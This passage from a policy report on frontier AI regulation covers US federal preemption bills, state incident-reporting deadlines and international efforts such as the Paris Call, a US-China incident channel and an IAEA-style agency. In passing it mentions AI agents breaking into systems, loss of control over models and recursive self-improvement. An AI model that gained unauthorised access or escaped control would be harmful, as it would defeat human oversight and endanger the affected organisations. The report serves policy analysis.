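California's whistleblower protections may survive, because employee protection isn't one of the three areas. That would matter because the bill itself doesn't protect whistleblowers. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to that omission and to the preemption of state safeguards. The June draft did protect whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

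The bill is also weaker than California's law on misleading statements. It bans false or misleading statements by developers only in certain documents that they publish or file, such as transparency reports and registration statements, while California forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. If section 9 displaced the California rule, a misleading press statement might no longer break any frontier AI law.

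### Trahan's change from a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would replace this ceiling with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and no public copy is known.

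*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

The Illinois deadline for reporting incidents shows the difference between the versions. Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that it has probably had a reportable incident, with no imminent danger to life. Assume each version is fully in force.

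| Version | Federal deadline | Illinois's 72-hour deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | None | Applies | 4 March, to Illinois |
| June draft | 15 days | Probably blocked for three years | 16 March, to federal and state regulators |
| July bill | 72 hours | Illinois can't enforce it | 4 March, to the Commerce Department |
| November outline | Not known | Stands if it counts as more protective | 4 March, if either deadline remains 72 hours |

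The June draft would have given the developer five times as long to report. Under the July bill, the developer would still have 72 hours, and Illinois's Attorney General could opt in to receive the report and sue if it was late. But the ceiling would prevent Illinois from later shortening the deadline to, say, 48 hours.

The July bill would also make more events reportable. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, whereas the state laws cover these events only if they cause death or injury. In that respect, the federal ceiling would be stricter than any current state law.

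Under a federal floor, someone must decide whether a state law is more protective, and by what test. If the revised bill keeps the 72-hour deadline, the Illinois deadline is no stricter and might not survive a provision-by-provision comparison. If a court instead compared the laws as a whole, it would have to weigh Illinois's narrower list of incidents against any stronger provisions in its law. Without a clear test in the statute, developers could spend years in court finding out which state rules still applied.

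### What each side wants

Industry groups mostly want one national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue that its economist attributes to faster AI adoption. About 94% of the saving therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

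The estimate is also weak evidence about frontier rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, across the whole field, while the three frontier laws put most of their duties on a few very large companies. On 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complained of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. That conflict is real, but preempting SB 53 wouldn't fix it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers doesn't regard preemption as an end in itself and would accept any harmonised national approach.

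Anthropic also supports a version of preemption. In the autumn it gave members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by asking a federal judge. This would protect companies from a mistaken order better than the FRONTIER Act does, but could be slower in an emergency.

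Many state legislators oppose a ceiling. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to challenge other state laws. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, signed the letter and told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That objection applies to the June draft but not to the FRONTIER Act, which has no three-year limit.

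Fiefia also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave subjects such as deepfakes and children's safety to the states. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility roughly this way. Yet Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own state bill, which would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. States can reasonably impose such requirements while there is no federal law, but doing so would be harder to defend once a strong one existed.

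EPIC would accept a strong federal law. Butler told the same panel that Congress should match the best state protections and let ordinary preemption resolve any direct conflicts. This would give developers much of the uniformity they want, because states have less reason to add rules when the federal ones are already good.

The administration wants a "minimally burdensome" standard. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been sceptical of bills that put strict requirements on companies. The FRONTIER Act would create a new federal office that could make rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in June officials were working with Senate Republicans on a separate package that combined preemption with protections for children and creators. So the president might reject the House bill over its federal duties even if it kept the ceiling.

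### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors must reintroduce it. A Democratic House is more likely to want a federal floor, which states could exceed.

But Democrats can't pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, four more than the party has. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. A floor may win Democratic votes but lose Republican ones, and a ceiling could do the opposite.

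The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One competing proposal would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress creates a safety agency, and another would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, enters the House in January with his own proposals, including independently verified safety standards.

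On the December panel, Butler didn't expect a federal law to be signed within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident of a comprehensive one. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would cover much. Companies should therefore prepare for New York's and Illinois's laws to take effect on schedule. California may also add to its own rules. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation to fill what it called a federal gap.

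### The voluntary federal track

Shortly before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a model before release, Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

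The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has access to models before release, which none of the three state laws gives a state regulator. But companies can decline to take part, and a government test doesn't excuse them from any state duty. California and New York can accept only a federal rule on incident reporting, so a pre-release review doesn't qualify.

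The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains commitments on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight that overlap with the Illinois audit and parts of the FRONTIER Act. But the accord is voluntary and does not override state law.

The first known steps under the accord are OpenAI's pilot with outside evaluators and the timetable for auditors and board committees that the signatories agreed with officials on 3 December. No company is publicly known to have completed an audit under the accord by early December. An auditor hired for the accord could perhaps also do the Illinois audit, but only if it met that state's rules on competence and independence.

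## What can international agreements add?

A federal law could settle the rules within the United States, but it wouldn't oblige the US government to warn another government that an American model had entered its systems, or let the EU's AI Office rely on an American audit. Governments would have to agree on those things. So far they have produced one general treaty on AI, which leaves frontier developers to national law, and several voluntary texts that deal with the developers more directly.

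### The existing instruments, from most to least binding

The treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. Signatories must also ratify the convention before they become parties to it.

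The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI places duties on governments, so it would affect a frontier developer only if a government passed a law to carry it out. A government that ratifies it must make sure that its own authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also address the risks from other companies, but it can choose how. The convention contains no compute threshold, testing standard or deadline for incident reports. It doesn't require governments to cover national security, and it mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use.

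The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 have no legal force, but they are much more specific. The companies promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and publish a framework covering these steps by February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The 16 original signatories included the large American laboratories, China's Zhipu AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

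About 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. Most of the commitments later reappeared in the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice, but only the Code kept a version of the promise to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. No government is publicly known to have objected on that ground.

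In 2023 the G7 countries adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. It lists eleven actions in areas such as risk management, information sharing and security. In 2025 the OECD began to collect and publish companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) explains that the questionnaire covers safety incidents, how companies identify and reduce risks, and their wider commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to file.

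No regulator is publicly known to accept an OECD filing in place of a report that its own law requires. The filing describes a company's general practice, so it couldn't replace a report on one model, but it could cover much of what goes into a framework. Da Mota and colleagues suggested that governments make filing compulsory, or write national reporting rules that are compatible with the questionnaire. But the G7 leaders' statement that month (G7, 2025) was mainly about getting governments and small businesses to adopt AI. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, noted how little attention the summit gave to the most advanced models.

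The national AI safety institutes have a network of their own, which started in November 2024 with ten members. They include the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Kenya, but not China. It now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members promise little beyond working together, but they have run tests jointly:

- in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, performance in several languages and invented facts;
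- in a second exercise, members tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that people had to check the automated graders;
- in July 2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, and found that small choices in how they set up a test could change the result.

These results are more informative about testing than about the models. They are still useful, because an authority can't sensibly accept a foreign test until it knows why two laboratories running the same test get different answers. None of the exercises produced a result that a company could use to meet a legal duty.

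The UN's AI bodies have the least binding force. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence each year, and an annual dialogue in which governments compare policies. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Neither can demand documents from a developer or test a model. The United States voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026. China has long preferred the UN as a forum, and at talks with American officials in 2024 it called for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

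### The Paris Call

Governments returned to the subject in 2026, after Mythos and the summer's break-ins. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called for stronger international regulation at the G7 summit he hosted in June (DPA, *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies*, 2026). On 9 November he brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, mostly by video. The meeting ended with a declaration known as the Paris Call.

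Six governments signed the international declaration on AI safety and security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relays the Canadian government's list, also names ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four non-profits. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Japan and the UK took part in the meeting but aren't on the list, although one Canadian news report counts Japan among the supporters.

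The official text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), opens with the argument that neither a state nor a company nor an international organisation can manage these risks alone. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what follows:

- governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating models, which draws on the institutes' network and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control;
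- they will publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format, in one public repository;
- they will strengthen early warnings and incident reports, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation;
- developers will allow qualified independent experts to evaluate their models and will build in ways to shut them down;
- governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

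Some of this goes beyond current law. California's law does not require a shutdown mechanism, and no current law provides for showing developers' test results side by side in a single format. A public repository would make it much easier to see when two companies have set different thresholds for the same risk.

But the signatories set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". The Seoul commitments give slightly more reason for optimism, since legislators later made much of that text compulsory, although they took more than a year and left out the promise that would have burdened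 companies most.

### The EU's push and Canada's proposed board

The EU has the most detailed binding rules, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) points out that the list of participants in Paris included no official EU representative. The EU is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN instead. Uuk, citing a Financial Times report, writes that EU officials hope the Republicans' losses in the November elections will make agreement with Washington easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. The UK plans to make AI a top priority of its G20 presidency in 2027.

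At the UN in September, 20 countries including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey proposed that members explore creating an international institution. It would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to their statement, quoted in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

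Canada's proposal is a Technology Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney first suggested in mid-September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). It is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the banking crisis. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It recommends standards and reviews whether its members follow them, but its decisions aren't legally binding, and it leaves inspecting banks to national supervisors.

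Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants the new board to do more than the financial board it is modeled on. He said it would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would then need its own testers, access to unreleased models and a plan for what happens if a model fails. A board closer to the financial one would be easier to set up. It could maintain a common form for reporting incidents, agree on definitions and review how each country enforces its rules, while the safety institutes did the testing.

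Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts in September, and three campaign groups have asked EU leaders to support it. On 3 December he said the need had become more urgent, but he didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the board would definitely go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

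The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, are negotiating bilaterally. Their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. American officials wanted to discuss the risk of AI escaping human control, but the Chinese delegation treated this as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said one purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports.

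In September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular exchange on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. The two announcements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, and the White House gave no starting date, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

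In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, described what the planned US-China channel would need to work. Each government would first need domestic rules that require companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to systems in either country.

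The United States isn't ready to share incident reports with other governments. No federal rule requires companies to report AI incidents, and even the state laws probably wouldn't have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in. If the same agents had entered a Chinese company's servers and hurt nobody, the White House might have had no official report to pass on. China has emergency guidelines for AI incidents, but they aren't binding.

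Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The published results were more limited. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) announces an action plan for relations in general, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for more coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control.

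Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had reached a more definite agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The agreement also concerns armies rather than developers, so it would not change a company's safety framework. By early December neither government was publicly known to have used the incident channel. Trump and Xi expected to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

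### Why agreement is hard

American opposition predates the current dispute over frontier models. In February 2025, 58 countries including China signed a declaration on "open" and "ethical" AI in Paris, but the United States and the UK did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The Trump administration has also threatened trade retaliation over EU digital rules. In August 2025 the president threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he thought discriminated against American companies. That December, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target.

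Those disputes were about online platforms and digital taxes, not the AI Act's duties for models. But the companies most exposed to a large fine under the Act are American, so the first such fine could easily start another dispute. The threat alone may make the Commission hesitate to open a case. An agreement with Washington would reduce that danger, but the US would probably ask for lighter enforcement in return.

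China is similarly suspicious. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. American policy gives them some reason to. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote use of advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes this source of friction.

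Secrecy makes both rivalries worse. A frank report on what a model can do shows competitors how far ahead its developer is. Trump voiced this concern in September, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Jamaica Gleaner, *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, 2026). The Paris signatories avoided the problem by promising to publish only results that aren't sensitive, which could leave out the most important ones.

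Countries without frontier developers have little to bargain with, but they can still be victims, as Australia was in the Medicare case. Sierra Leone attended the Paris meeting but didn't sign the declaration. Most governments lack the staff to test a model themselves. The World Internet Conference lists shared testing tools and training among its five priorities for joint action, alongside evaluation, verification, incident response, and rules for agents and open models. A policy paper by Yoshua Bengio and others, which the Paris Peace Forum (2025) promoted, goes further and proposes that states pool computing power, data and talent to develop advanced AI together.

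Smaller companies have a related worry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, warned in September that a few Silicon Valley companies might set the standards and "pull up the ladder behind them". Cohere signed the Paris Call two months later.

### An agency that would inspect national regulators

The most developed proposals borrow from the governance of nuclear energy. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would also promote research and share AI's benefits.

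National regulators would still regulate companies directly. They would need advance notice of every frontier training run, and might later require a risk assessment or approval before it starts. They would also check developers' security, collect usage reports from large data centres, and eventually decide whether a model can be released after independent tests. The agency would make these national systems compatible and check that they work. It would grow out of the institutes' network and start by running evaluations. It would then agree on safeguards through the AI summits, monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres.

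Inspectors wouldn't have to read anyone's code. In one method that Belfield cites, an auditor sends a computing puzzle to randomly chosen chips that the operator has declared idle. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Suppose 5% of the supposedly idle chips are secretly at work, and the auditor tests 60 of them. The chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

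The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing, which partly answers the objection about secrecy. The method can't find chips in a data centre that inspectors don't know about, so the proposal includes a register of advanced chips with random checks on who holds them.

Access to chips would also be the reason to join, because only countries whose regulatory systems the agency had certified could import the most advanced ones. Belfield argues that the chip trade is easier to police than the nuclear trade, because only one to three companies in the world can perform many of the steps in making AI chips, while each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

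Access to chips is the weakest incentive for China, the country that most needs to join. The United States already denies China its best chips. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of the second-tier chips it may buy because it is building its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. Beijing would have to admit inspectors in return for chips it is trying to do without, under a scheme that began as an American export control.

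A defender could reply that rivals have cooperated on inspection before. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, largely because neither wanted other countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI models from criminals and terrorists. This answers part of the objection, but nuclear inspections are compulsory mainly for countries without nuclear weapons and largely voluntary for the established nuclear powers. Under the same arrangement, an AI agency would inspect many countries that have no frontier developer, while inspections would be largely voluntary for the two countries that have most of them.

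The plan also relies on training compute to indicate how dangerous a model is. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

### What needs a treaty

Most of the tasks that would help a developer comply with several laws don't need a treaty. Regulators can do them by agreeing with each other, sometimes after a change to national law.

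| Task | What it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A common incident form and shared definitions | Agreement between regulators | Each authority wants its own triggers |
| Joint tests and a common format for results | The institutes' network | Staff and access to models |
| Exchange of confidential incident reports | Agreement between regulators; in some places a change in the law | Protecting secrets |
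| Accepting another country's audit or report | National laws that allow it, plus an agreement | Differences in strictness |
| A duty to warn a foreign government about a breach | National reporting laws and a treaty | US–China distrust |
| Inspection of data centres on another country's territory | A treaty | Sovereignty and secrecy |
| A shared limit on training or release | A treaty with inspection | Each side fears that the other will cheat |

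A treaty is worth negotiating when one government has to rely on another to act against its own short-term interest. A regulator benefits from a common form even if some countries ignore it, but a country that halts a training run falls behind if its rival secretly continues. It therefore needs a binding promise from the rival and a way to verify it. Such a treaty seems far off while the US president rejects any international control.

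The duty to warn is more realistic, and it has a good precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to notify each other quickly of nuclear accidents that could affect another country. It entered into force the following month, during the Cold War. An AI version would oblige a government to warn another country when it learns that a model developed on its own territory has broken into systems in that country. Governments could agree to this without revealing how capable their models are or accepting inspections, but each would first need a law requiring its companies to report such events.
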